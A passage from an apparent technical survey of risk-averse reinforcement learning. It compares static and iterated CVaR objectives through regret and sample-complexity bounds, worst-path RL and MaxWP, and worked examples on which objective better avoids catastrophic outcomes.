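√( min{H, 1/(1 − α)} × H²SAK ),

for returns that can reach H. The bound contains neither w_min nor a factor that grows exponentially with H. The adversary can still make a state at step h up to 1/α^(h−1) times as likely, but discounting multiplies the rewards from there on by γ^(h−1), which cancels the increase. The condition is very restrictive for a strongly risk-averse agent. At α = 0.05, a reward one step later could count for at most 5% of its face value. At α = 0.95, the condition allows an ordinary discount factor of 0.95.

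### The supremal visitation ratio

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure the difficulty of such problems directly. For each policy, they compare how likely the agent is to visit a state in the worst-case environment and in the training environment. The supremal visitation ratio, C_vr, is the largest value of

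visitation probability in the worst case / visitation probability in training

over all policies, steps and states. They study uncertainty sets based on total variation and on two other measures of the difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the χ² divergence. CVaR's set is not among them.

For CVaR's set, the ratio C_vr is the largest value of w̃/w. Du and colleagues' regret proof uses w_min and α^(H−1) only to bound this ratio, so their result also holds with √C_vr in place of the minimum of the two factors. C_vr is never larger than 1/w_min or 1/α^(H−1), and it can be much smaller than both. In the nine-step chain, C_vr and 1/w_min are both 1,000. If we add a state that the agent reaches with probability 0.000001 and that gives the full reward from then on, 1/w_min rises to a million, but C_vr stays at 1,000 because the adversary never sends the agent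 to such a good state. The factor in the regret is then about 32 with C_vr and 1,000 with w_min.

For total variation sets, He and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret with a leading term of order √(C_vr × S³AH⁴K). They also prove that for each of their three kinds of set, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(C_vr × K) on some problem. The upper and lower bounds match in C_vr and K but not in S, A or H. The hard problems resemble the chains of Du and colleagues, with a decisive state that the agent rarely reaches in training but often reaches in the worst case. In one family of problems, C_vr is 2^(2A), so the regret is at least of order 2^A × √K.

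He et al. also varied C_vr in a small task with three steps, six states and ten actions. For a fixed number of training episodes, the learned policy fell further short of the best one as C_vr increased.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, object that nobody can know in advance whether C_vr is small. They propose an algorithm whose regret bounds do not contain C_vr. For a χ² set of radius σ, the bound is of order √(H⁴(1 + σ)SAK), and they present a lower bound of the same order. For KL sets, the bound contains a factor of exp(H²), which is already about 72 billion at H = 5. The work appeared in 2026 as *ORVIT* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026), and in its abstract they claim sublinear regret under minimal assumptions.

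The χ² bound is hard to reconcile with a chain of fair coin tosses. At each step, heads moves the agent along the chain and tails leads to a safe state with full reward. After H − 2 heads in a row, the agent chooses between two actions with failure rates of 0.05 and 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues use a formula in which an adversary with a χ² set of radius σ can raise a probability p to p + √(σp(1 − p)). For a fair coin and σ = 1, this is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the adversary can make every toss come up heads. CVaR's set at α = 0.5 allows the same distortion.

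In the worst case, the agent is therefore certain to face the choice, although in training it does so only once in 2^(H−2) episodes. The adversary raises the two failure rates to about 0.27 and 0.4, so the choice still matters. If the difference between the actions shrinks as K grows, the argument that Du and colleagues apply to their second chain gives a lower bound on regret of order √(2^H × K). The chain has only about H states, so a bound polynomial in H and S cannot hold for it when episodes are long. Either the χ² theorem needs a further condition or it is wrong. The lower-bound example of Ghosh and colleagues does not reveal the problem because it has only one random transition, so the visitation ratio is at most 2 with a fair coin.

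### Reaching states or estimating tails?

Iterated CVaR could be hard to learn because the agent rarely reaches the states that matter, or because it needs many observations in those states to estimate the worst fraction α of outcomes. A generative model, which is a simulator that returns a sample next state for any state and action, separates these two difficulties because the agent does not have to reach a state by acting.

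Deng and colleagues analyse this case for endless episodes with a discount factor γ. Their algorithm, ICVaR-VI, requests the same number of samples for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities, and applies the iterated CVaR recursion until the values settle. To find a policy whose value is within ε of the best from every state, it needs at most on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²)

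samples in total. The length of an episode corresponds roughly to 1/(1 − γ), so the requirement grows only as a power of the horizon. It also does not depend on how rare any state is. In the nine-step chain, about 2,000 samples per action would replace the two million episodes.

Deng and colleagues list their result beside the bound of Du and colleagues, converted to the same form, and describe theirs as tighter. With α = 0.05 and an effective horizon of 5, the converted bound is larger by a factor of 160,000 × S. Most of this difference comes from the simulator rather than a better analysis, because an agent without a simulator cannot avoid the factor of 1/α⁴ = 160,000 in the second chain of Du and colleagues.

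The tail itself still adds to the cost. Deng and colleagues prove that some problems require at least on the order of

(1 − γα)SA / ((1 − γ)⁴αε²)

samples. For a fixed α below 1, the upper and lower bounds agree on S, A, ε and the horizon, but they differ by a factor of about 1/α when α is small. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the upper bound is 4,000,000 × SA/ε² and the lower bound is 191,000 × SA/ε². If α is at least γ, the upper bound improves to SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), the best rate for the average return. This is the same condition under which Lu and colleagues obtained a polynomial regret bound without a simulator.

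*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) extends the simulator analysis to the wider family that includes CVaR and the entropic measures. For CVaR, their general upper bound is SA/((1 − γ)⁶α²ε²), a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² larger than the specialised bound of Deng and colleagues. They also give a lower bound of order SA/((1 − γ)²α²ε²) and conclude that 1/α² is the correct dependence on α. Their lower bound would exceed the earlier one when α is below roughly (1 − γ)².

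An example with a single random draw gives reason to doubt the 1/α². Write M for the highest possible return, 1/(1 − γ), and suppose the next state is worth 0 with probability b and M otherwise. If b is below α, the CVaR is M(1 − b/α), so estimating it to within g requires estimating b to within αg/M. That takes about b × M²/(α²g²) samples, which is at most M²/(αg²) because b is below α. If b is clearly above α, the CVaR is 0 and the exact value of b doesn't matter. Because the bad outcome is rare, the number of samples needed grows with 1/α instead of 1/α², the same saving as in the bandit problem for static CVaR.

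Mortensen and Talebi's general formula contains a factor that equals 1 − α² for CVaR. At the critical failure rate b = α, the variance of the draw suggests a factor of α(1 − α) instead. Their lower bound would then grow as 1/α and would always be below that of Deng and colleagues. Chen's variance argument for static CVaR also suggests that 1/α is the true rate when ε is small. If so, the upper bound of Deng and colleagues could be improved.

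The simulator results show that the main difficulty is reaching the states, whatever the exact power of α. Having to reach them produces the exponential factor and the dependence on w_min, while estimating tails contributes one or two factors of 1/α.

### One algorithm for both objectives

The bounds for static and iterated CVaR come from different algorithms and proofs, so their differences are harder to attribute to the objectives. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill et al., 2024) provides a closer comparison by analysing one algorithm under both objectives. In each episode, the agent runs two policies and receives no numerical rewards, only a judge's preference between the two resulting trajectories. The judge is more likely to prefer the trajectory with the higher reward, which is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.

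The algorithm keeps a set of transition probabilities and a set of reward functions that are consistent with the data. It discards every policy that is not optimal under any combination of the two. It then runs the two remaining policies whose values could differ the most, because comparing them is likely to be informative. Only the formula for a policy's value changes between the objectives.

For both objectives, Zhao and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors. The iterated bound contains 1/(α√w_min), as Du and colleagues' bound does, and another term that grows as the rarest feature of a trajectory becomes less likely to appear. The static bound contains 1/α but neither w_min nor the probability of the rarest feature. Two constructed problems show that rare states and rare features can each slow learning under iterated CVaR. Because the feedback,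 the algorithm and most of the analysis are the same for both objectives, these results support the view that the objective itself causes the dependence on rare states.

The experiments by Zhao and colleagues do not test this difference, because they did not vary how rarely the agent reached the important states. They used a task with four states, three actions and six steps, and ran each algorithm 50 times at each of four risk levels. The regret of Zhao and colleagues' algorithm eventually grew more slowly than K under both objectives.

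### The two objectives side by side

The table compares bounds for learning by interaction when the total return lies between 0 and 1. The iterated bounds from Du and colleagues are divided by H to fit this scale. All entries omit constants, logarithmic factors and terms that grow more slowly than √K. The static upper bound is from Chen, and the static lower bound is Wang and colleagues' bound for α below 1/2.

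| | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| What the best action depends on | State, step and budget | State and step |
| Adversary's largest factor | 1/α for a whole trajectory | 1/α for each transition, up to 1/α^(H−1) in total |
| Upper bound on regret | √(SAK/α) | min{1/√w_min, 1/√(α^(H−1))} × S√(HAK)/α |
| Lower bound on regret | √(SAK/α) | √(AK/(α × w_min)) in one problem, √(AK/α^(H−1))/H in another |
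| Dependence of the upper bound on α | 1/√α | 1/α if w_min sets the bound, otherwise 1/α^((H+1)/2) |
| Dependence of the upper bound on H | None | √H if w_min sets the bound, otherwise exponential |
| Dependence on rare states | None | Up to 1/√w_min, or more precisely √C_vr |
| Upper bound for S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, α = 0.05 | 28√K | 40,000√K if w_min = 0.001 |

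## What happens when only the worst possible path counts?

As α goes to 0, static and iterated CVaR both become the smallest total reward that can occur. In a fixed environment, an agent can learn to maximise this quantity with total regret that stays below a constant, however many episodes it runs. However, the constant can be enormous, and the agent can never determine from its data alone that it has finished learning.

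### The worst-path recursion

Du and colleagues trace this objective, Worst Path RL, to Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994). The recursion is the one for iterated CVaR with a minimum in place of the CVaR:

Qₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + min of Vₕ₊₁(s′) over all s′ with p(s′|s,a) > 0.

Working back to the first step gives V₁(s₁), the lowest return of any trajectory that can occur under the policy. The static and iterated objectives are the same here, as they are at α = 1, so the agent needs no budget.

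A transition probability matters only in whether it is zero. A disaster lowers an action's value by the same amount whether it follows once in a million tries or nine times in ten. The agent therefore gains nothing by making a disaster less likely unless it can rule the disaster out. If every action can lead to the same worst outcome, all actions have the same value.

### How small α has to be

Both objectives reach the worst-path limit before α reaches zero. The CVaR of the next state's value equals the minimum once the worst next state has a probability of at least α, because that state then makes up the entire worst α fraction of outcomes. Deng and colleagues point out that iterated CVaR equals the worst-path value whenever α is at most p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the environment.

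Static CVaR equals the worst-path value when α is at most the total probability of the trajectories with the lowest return. An episode of H steps has H − 1 transitions that affect the return, so this probability can be as low as p_min^(H−1).

Suppose an episode returns 0 after three bad transitions in a row, each with probability 0.01, and returns 1 otherwise. The catastrophe has probability 0.000001. Static CVaR is 1 − 0.000001/α for any α above that probability. Iterated CVaR is 1 − (0.01/α)³ for any α above 0.01.

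| α | Iterated CVaR | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.992 | 0.99998 |
| 0.02 | 0.875 | 0.99995 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |

Iterated CVaR falls from 0.875 to 0 when α is halved from 0.02 to 0.01, while static CVaR barely changes. To get worst-case behaviour from static CVaR, a designer would have to set α 10,000 times lower than for iterated CVaR. With ten such transitions instead of three, static CVaR would reach the worst case only at α = 10⁻²⁰ or below, while iterated CVaR would still reach it at 0.01.

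### An algorithm without an exploration bonus

Du and colleagues' algorithm for this objective, MaxWP, is simpler than ICVaR-RM. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step and computes

Q̂ₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + min of V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) over the next states s′ it has observed after a in s.

The algorithm then sets V̂ₕ(s) to the highest Q̂ₕ(s,a), follows the maximising actions for one episode and records any new transitions. It does not estimate probabilities.

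The agent needs no exploration bonus because transitions it has not yet seen can only make its estimates too high. The minimum over the next states it has observed is never lower than the minimum over all possible next states. An action the agent has never tried has no observed next states, and the published pseudocode does not give its value. That value must be the highest return still possible, because if it were zero, the agent might never try the action.

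This optimism also helps the agent find transitions it has missed. If its policy is not optimal, the value it computes for the starting state is higher than the policy's true worst-case return. The policy's worst trajectory must therefore contain at least one transition the agent has never observed, because otherwise the backward calculation would have accounted for that trajectory. The agent has some chance of observing the missing transition when it follows the policy.

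New observations can only lower the estimates, and there are finitely many transitions to discover. Once the estimates are correct for the states that an optimal policy can reach, and the agent chooses optimal actions there, further data will not change those choices, so regret stops growing.

### What the constant depends on

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of MaxWP is at most of order

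Σ H × ln(SA/δ) / (v(s,a) × p(s,a)),

where the sum runs over all state–action pairs. Here p(s,a) is the smallest positive transition probability out of the pair. The other factor, v(s,a), is the probability that the agent visits the pair at least once in an episode, under whichever policy makes this least likely without making it impossible. The number of episodes, K, does not appear.

The agent needs about 1/p(s,a) tries to see the rarest next state and about 1/v(s,a) episodes for each try. It can lose up to H in each of those episodes. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the chance of missing it in all n tries is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 1% after about 4,600 tries. If the agent gets to try the transition only once in 100 episodes, that takes about 460,000 episodes.

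With 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.01, the constants in the proof give a more conservative bound of about 14 million episodes for this one pair, partly because the guarantee has to hold for every pair at once.

Du and colleagues show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. For their lower bound, they take the chain from their first bound for iterated CVaR and change the final decision. One action always leads to the state that gives a reward of 0.8 per step. The other usually leads there too but occasionally leads to the state that gives 0.2, and the agent can't tell the two actions apart until it sees this happen.

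Suppose the agent reaches the decision once in 100 episodes, the bad transition has a probability of 0.001, and six steps remain. On average, the agent then needs 100,000 episodes with the wrong policy to see the transition. Each episode adds 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to the regret, for a total of 360,000. In general, the lower bound is of order H/(v(s,a) × p(s,a)) for the hardest suboptimal pair, while the upper bound sums over all pairs and includes a logarithm.

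The published proof needs two corrections. First, the chain's initial state also leads directly to the state with reward 0.2, so the worst path has a low return whatever the agent decides later. With n states in the chain, a wrong decision therefore adds only 0.2 × (n − 1) to the regret, rather than 0.6 for every remaining step. Removing this direct transition restores the claimed bound.

Second, the proof assumes that every algorithm with sublinear regret must observe the bad transition, but an agent that chooses the safe action by default may never observe it. The same agent would incur the full regret if the two actions swapped roles, so the bound still holds for at least one of the two versions of the problem.

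### Why the bounds for small α still grow without limit

The regret bounds for iterated CVaR in the earlier sections go to infinity as α goes to 0, yet regret is constant in the limit. These results don't conflict, because they hold for different collections of environments.

The lower bounds for CVaR use a new environment for each α, in which the decisive failures have probability at or just below α and so become rarer as α shrinks. MaxWP's constant applies to one fixed environment, where lowering α below p_min no longer changes the objective. Deng and colleagues make the same point about their own lower bound, whose hard problems contain transitions with probability below α.

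In the nine-step chain from the earlier sections, a small decrease in α changes the problem abruptly. At α = 0.05, choosing the action with a failure rate of 0.05 over the one with 0.045 adds 0.3 to the regret per episode. At α = 0.045, the bad state accounts for the entire worst fraction of outcomes under either action, so both actions are worth 1. All policies are then equally good, and the regret is zero from the first episode.

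However, no single constant works for all environments. If the bad transition in Du and colleagues' lower-bound problem occurs on average once in K episodes with the risky action, the agent has at least a 37% chance of not seeing it in K episodes. Unless it sees the transition, it cannot know which action is safe, so its expected regret is proportional to K in at least one of the two versions of the problem.

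The upper bound for ICVaR-RM grows instead because its exploration bonus contains H/α, which keeps rising as α falls, even after the objective has stopped changing. If α is at most p_min, the objective is the same as in Worst Path RL, so an agent can use MaxWP and have constant regret. It needs to observe a transition only once to know that it can occur. At larger values of α, it has to estimate probabilities, and its errors shrink only as 1/√n.

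### How many samples a simulator needs

With a generative model, the agent doesn't have to wait to reach a state, so the factor v(s,a) disappears. For this case, Deng and colleagues adapt their simulator algorithm by running the worst-path recursion, with discounting, over the next states that appeared in N samples per state–action pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds an optimal policy if N is at least

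(2/p_min) × (1 + 2 ln(SA/δ)).

The total number of samples is of order SA/p_min, up to a logarithmic factor. With 10 states, 4 actions, p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that comes to about 35,000 samples per state-action pair, or 1.4 million in all.

The worst-path bound depends on neither the horizon nor the required accuracy ε, because the recursion is exact once every possible next state has appeared. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and α = p_min = 0.001, this bound is 1,000 × SA, while the general bound for iterated CVaR is 10¹² × SA. Both bounds apply to the same objective at this α, so the general bound is extremely loose.

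Deng and colleagues also give a lower bound of order SA/p_min. Their published example mistakenly gives the bad transition probability 1 − p_min, so the agent would see it almost immediately. The rest of the proof uses p_min, which is clearly what they intended. The example also has only one state with a real choice, between two actions. Obtaining the factor SA requires many such states, with more actions in each.

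The recursion does not use p_min, but the formula for N does. A user therefore needs a positive lower bound on p_min to calculate from the theorem how many samples to request. They cannot safely estimate this bound from the samples, because the transitions that matter most are those that have not appeared in them.

### Why the agent cannot tell when to stop

The same problem arises without a simulator. MaxWP eventually follows an optimal policy in every episode, but the agent has no way to detect when it has begun to do so. Du and colleagues cannot construct confidence intervals for a minimum, so they leave identifying the best policy in Worst Path RL as an open problem.

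If a transition has probability q, overlooking it changes the CVaR of the next state's value by at most qH/α. If the agent hasn't seen the transition after many tries, q is probably small, and so is the possible error. But the minimum of the next state's value can change by as much as H, no matter how small q is. To certify its policy, the agent would have to show that q is zero, which no finite number of tries can do.

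Researchers in probabilistic verification have met the same difficulty. In statistical model checking, they simulate a system to estimate, for example, how likely it is to reach a given state. To end a simulation safely, they may need to know that the system can never leave the set of states it is in. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, solve this by assuming a known lower limit on p_min. If an action can leave the set at all, n tries miss this with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To keep the risk below δ, it is enough to try the action

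n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

times. This is the calculation that gave 4,600 tries above. A worst-path agent could use the same rule for every state and action, with δ divided among all the transitions it might miss. The rule is only as good as the assumed limit, though. If an agent stops after 4,600 tries because it believes p_min is 0.001, it has a 63% chance of missing a transition with probability 0.0001.

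*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) had already used the minimum transition probability in this way for systems without decisions. Ashok and colleagues consider knowledge of this probability a fairly light assumption in many applications. In chemistry, for instance, researchers typically know bounds on reaction rates.

Alternatively, if the agent is given the number of next states for each action, it can repeat an action until it has reached all of them. Ashok and colleagues compared the two kinds of information on 16 verification tasks, each with a 30-minute limit. Their algorithm returned an interval for the probability of reaching a target. Given only the limit on p_min, it returned an interval narrower than 0.1 in 6 tasks, and in 5 tasks the interval did not shrink. When the algorithm was also given the number of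 next states, the interval was narrower than 0.1 in all 16.

This knowledge would help a worst-path agent even more, because it needs only the list of possible next states, not their probabilities. Once the list was complete, the agent could stop searching, certain that it had missed none, although finding a rare next state with probability p would still take about 1/p tries.

### The same obstacle in temporal-logic goals

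Linear temporal logic is a formal language for goals such as "eventually reach state h" or "never enter state q". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads to h and which to q. Either action moves the agent with probability p and otherwise leaves it in place.

In N tries, the agent sees an informative transition with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For any N, this bound approaches zero as p does, so no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a fixed number of tries without knowing something about p. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a similar impossibility proof for safety goals, which require that something bad never happens.

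Yang and colleagues prove that the difficulty affects exactly the goals with no fixed deadline. A transition with probability 0.001 per step causes failure in about 0.9% of nine-step episodes, so overlooking it hardly matters, but in an endless run it is certain to occur eventually. Worst Path RL has a fixed deadline, but it scores a policy by its worst possible path, so a single rare transition can still determine the policy's value.

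*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known lower bound on p_min with a series of guesses. The agent tries to maximise its probability of reaching a target. In stage k, it assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and also sets its tolerances for error and failure to 1/2ᵏ. If p_min is 0.001, the guess is correct from stage 10 onwards, because 1/2¹⁰ is about 0.00098.

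The allowed failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail. Palasamudram and colleagues conclude that the agent produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. Their formula for that stage depends on p_min and on the gap between the best policies and the next best, neither of which the agent knows. Like MaxWP, their algorithm eventually settles on optimal policies without indicating when it has done so.

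## Which objective is better at avoiding catastrophic trajectories?

Neither objective is better in every case. Iterated CVaR, which its supporters present as the safer choice, is far stricter when a catastrophe requires several bad draws in a row. But when any one of many small risks is enough to cause a catastrophe, it can be more lenient than static CVaR at the same α. It can rank a policy with a 9.6% chance of catastrophe above one with a 0.25% chance. Static CVaR ranks those two policies correctly, but it stops distinguishing between policies once the chance of catastrophe reaches α.

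### The claim that iterated CVaR is safer

Du and colleagues argue that iterated CVaR gives an agent a stronger incentive to avoid catastrophic states. Deng and colleagues write that static CVaR "may permit the agent to visit catastrophic states" if the risk to the total reward is acceptable, whereas iterated CVaR keeps the agent out of them throughout the trajectory. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes iterated CVaR as a principled way to guarantee safety in each decision.

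The earlier choice between a sure 4 and a gamble gives this view some support. Once in the bad state, the static agent accepted a 10% risk of getting nothing, and the iterated agent did not.

In the medical example that Du and colleagues offer as support, both objectives favour the same treatment once the arithmetic is corrected. A small change to the example makes them disagree. If the treatment with two 1% risks leaves even its most successful patients with a cost of 0.5 instead of 0, its static cost is 0.501, which is the published figure, and its iterated cost is 0.52. The other treatment has two 5% risks in a row and a cost of 0.4 after a single bad draw, which give it a static cost of 0.43 and an iterated cost of 1. Static CVaR then favours the treatment that kills 0.25% of patients, and iterated CVaR favours the one that kills 0.01%.

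In another version of their work, Du and colleagues use two financial products instead. Each involves two random draws, and the investor loses everything if both go badly. The table gives the result as a share of the money invested, with α = 0.05.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each draw goes badly | 1% | 5% |
| Money left after one bad draw | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Money left after no bad draws | 1 | 1 |
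| Chance of losing everything | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| Chance of losing at least 90% | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Average result | 0.982 | 0.983 |
| Static CVaR | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Iterated CVaR | 0.67 | 0 |

The figures Du and colleagues print for static CVaR, 0.98208 and 0.98325, are the average results. The correct static CVaR values still favour product B, while iterated CVaR favours product A, so the two objectives do lead to different choices in this example.

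Whether the example shows that iterated CVaR is safer depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Product A, the iterated choice, is 25 times less likely than the static choice to lose all the investor's money, but about eight times more likely to lose at least 90% of it. Most investors would probably regard losing 90% as a catastrophe too, and by that standard the static choice is safer.

### Ranking policies by their chance of catastrophe

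A cleaner test uses only two outcomes. Let the return be 0 after a catastrophe and 1 otherwise, and let p be the total probability of catastrophe. Static CVaR then depends only on p:

static CVaR = max(0, 1 − p/α).

Iterated CVaR also depends on how the risk is spread over the episode. If each of n steps carries the same risk q of immediate catastrophe, and q is below α, the recursion multiplies the value by 1 − q/α at every step, so

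iterated CVaR = (1 − q/α)ⁿ.

The table compares four policies at α = 0.05, including the earlier two-draw catastrophe.

| How the catastrophe can happen | Total probability | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad draws in a row, 5% each | 0.25% | 0.95 | 0 |
| One bad draw in three steps, 1% each | 3.0% | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| One bad draw in ten steps, 1% each | 9.6% | 0 | 0.107 |
| One bad draw in ten steps, 2% each | 18.3% | 0 | 0.006 |

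Static CVaR ranks the first three policies correctly but ties the last two, although one is nearly twice as dangerous as the other. Iterated CVaR orders the last two correctly but ranks the safest policy last. A policy that takes 100 steps with a 1% risk each ends in catastrophe 63% of the time, yet its iterated value is slightly above 0, so it ranks above the two-draw policy.

Iterated CVaR is also higher than static CVaR in three of the four rows. If a trajectory ends in catastrophe after a single bad draw, it contains only one transition that the iterated adversary would make more likely, so the adversary can multiply the trajectory's probability by at most 1/α. The static adversary can do the same. The iterated adversary is more powerful only when bad draws follow one another.

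This can make the iterated agent less cautious than the static one. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure return of 0.1 and ten steps that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. The iterated agent values the risky option at 0.107, so it takes that option and accepts a catastrophe in almost one episode in ten. The static agent takes the sure return.

Many practical risks accumulate in this way. Muni and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that shortens its average journey by accepting a small probability of collision. Each moment of a drive carries some risk, and one collision is enough to make the whole drive catastrophic, so applying CVaR at every moment is not necessarily stricter than applying it once to the whole drive.

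### When several safeguards have to fail

The two-draw catastrophe resembles a system with a backup. Suppose a system has a single safeguard that fails in 5% of episodes, and each failure causes a catastrophe. At α = 0.05, both objectives give this system a value of 0. Now suppose it also has an independent backup, which is used only when the main safeguard fails and which itself fails in 5% of those cases. The backup reduces the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.25% and raises static CVaR from 0 to 0.95. Iterated CVaR stays at 0, so an agent with this objective would give up nothing to have the backup.

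That seems absurd if the failure rates are accurate and the failures are independent. But safeguards often fail together, for example because one power cut disables both. If the backup always failed along with the main safeguard, the real chance of catastrophe would still be 5% and the backup would be worthless. Iterated CVaR allows for this because its adversary can make the backup's failure certain once the main safeguard has failed.

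A designer has good reason to rank policies this way if they think each failure rate could be 20 times too low, but the ranking is wrong if they trust the rates.

### What an agent will give up for safety

If every trajectory returned 0 for a catastrophe and 1 otherwise, the average return would be 1 − p, where p is the probability of catastrophe. This average would rank every policy correctly, so no risk measure would be needed. Risk measures matter because safety competes with other rewards, so we also need to know how much ordinary return an agent will give up to make a catastrophe less likely.

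Under static CVaR at α = 0.05, reducing p by one percentage point when p is below α raises the objective by 0.2, 20 times as much as it raises the average return. While p stays above α, reducing it has no effect on the objective. An agent that cannot get p below 5% therefore has no reason under static CVaR to prefer a 6% chance of catastrophe to a 50% chance.

Under iterated CVaR, the rate falls gradually as the risk grows. Over ten steps, removing a risk of 0.1% per step raises the value from 0.82 to 1, about 18 times the effect on the average return. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.9% per step reduces p by almost the same amount but raises the value only from 0.107 to 0.137, about three times the effect on the average. The iterated agent will therefore give up much more average return to remove the last remaining risk than to reduce a large one by the same amount.

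The size of the loss matters as much as α. If the designer sets the return after a catastrophe to −99 instead of 0, the static value becomes 1 − 100p/α while p is below α, and the agent will give up 100 times as much for the same reduction in p. Both objectives penalize catastrophes without ruling them out, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

A designer can break the ties under static CVaR in two simple ways. The first is to raise α above the probabilities of catastrophe. At α = 0.2, ten steps with a 1% risk each have a static CVaR of 0.52, and ten steps with a 2% risk each have 0.09, so the safer policy ranks higher again. The second is to break ties by average return. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) develops this idea for costs. The agent starts with a plan that optimizes static CVaR. If it reaches a point that has no weight in the worst fraction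 of outcomes, it may switch to a plan with a lower average cost, as long as the total cost can never exceed the value at risk.

To check this condition, the agent works backwards to find the lowest worst-case cost it can guarantee from each state. In one example with α = 0.1, the best CVaR is a cost of 10. One action could lead to a total cost of 20, which would raise the CVaR above 10, so the agent is not allowed to switch to it.

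The same tie-break would help when every available policy has a chance of catastrophe above α. All of them then have a static CVaR of 0, and the one with the highest average return also has the lowest p.

### A catastrophe hidden behind a good state

As in the earlier coin example, iterated CVaR can give no weight to the only state that leads to the worst outcome, which can make an agent choose the more dangerous option. Suppose α = 0.05 and an agent chooses between two routes, each with a 5% chance of a delay that reduces its return to 0.1. Without a delay, the safe route always returns 1, but the dangerous route has a 4% risk of a catastrophe with a return of 0. The dangerous route therefore ends in catastrophe in 3.8% of episodes.

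If the agent on the dangerous route avoids the delay, it reaches a state worth 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2. The delay is worse than that, so it alone makes up the worst 5% of next states at the start, and both routes have an iterated value of 0.1. If the dangerous route gave an extra reward of 0.01 at the outset, the iterated agent would choose it.

Static CVaR is 0.1 for the safe route. For the dangerous one it is

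(0.038 × 0 + 0.012 × 0.1) / 0.05 = 0.024,

or 0.034 with the extra payment, so the static agent chooses the safe route. This contradicts the claim that iterated CVaR keeps an agent away from catastrophic states at any point in the trajectory. The backward recursion does optimise the agent's actions after it has avoided the delay, but by then it may have no safe action left.

### Inequalities between the two objectives

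Neither value is always the larger one at the same α, but a general inequality does hold if the static level is much stricter. Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Martingale Characterizations Of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems*, state it for nested CVaR with a separate level at each stage, and credit it to earlier work by Xin and Shapiro. For rewards and a single level α, it says that over T random draws

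iterated CVaR at level α ≥ static CVaR at level αᵀ.

The inequality holds because the iterated adversary can make a trajectory at most 1/αᵀ times as likely, and this is the only limit on a static adversary at level αᵀ. In the two-draw catastrophe, both sides of the inequality are 0. The inequality is not very informative for long episodes. With ten draws and α = 0.05, the static level is about 10⁻¹³, and static CVaR at that level is effectively the worst possible return in most problems.

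Iterated CVaR also has an upper bound, the average return, because each CVaR in the recursion is at most the corresponding mean. No static CVaR at a fixed level below 1 gives a tighter upper bound in every problem, because a catastrophe behind a good but rare first state can lower static CVaR at that level without changing the iterated value, much as on the dangerous route.

A designer can make iterated CVaR less extreme by using the level α^(1/T) at each of the T draws. These levels multiply to α, so by the inequality the iterated value is never below static CVaR at level α. For α = 0.05 and ten draws, the level per draw is 0.74. The two-draw catastrophe is then worth 0.995, ten steps of 1% are worth 0.87 and ten steps of 2% are worth 0.76, which is the correct order. However, the average returns are 0.998, 0.90 and 0.82, so the agent is only slightly more cautious than one that ignores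 risk.

### What a high value guarantees

A low iterated value may be a false alarm, as with the backup safeguard, but a high one is informative. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a catastrophe always gives 0. If a policy has a positive static CVaR of v, its chance of catastrophe is at most

α(1 − v).

If it has an iterated CVaR of v, its chance of catastrophe is at most

1 − v^α.

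The iterated limit follows from a bound on a single draw. If the draw has catastrophe probability q, its value is at most 1 − q/α (or 0, if that is negative), which is never more than (1 − q)^(1/α). The backward recursion preserves this relation at every step, so the value at the start is at most (1 − p)^(1/α). Solving for p gives the limit.

| Value of the policy at α = 0.05 | Highest p under static CVaR | Highest p under iterated CVaR |
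|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 10.9% |

The two guarantees are almost identical when values are high. If an agent can find a policy with an iterated CVaR close to the maximum, that policy is safe by either standard. The claims of Du and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues are most accurate in tasks where such a policy exists. When every option carries substantial risk, the objectives differ and the static guarantee is stronger.

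All of this assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. If its estimates are wrong, the static guarantee can fail in proportion to the resulting error in the probabilities of whole trajectories, and small errors at each step can multiply over an episode.

### An experiment with both kinds of agent

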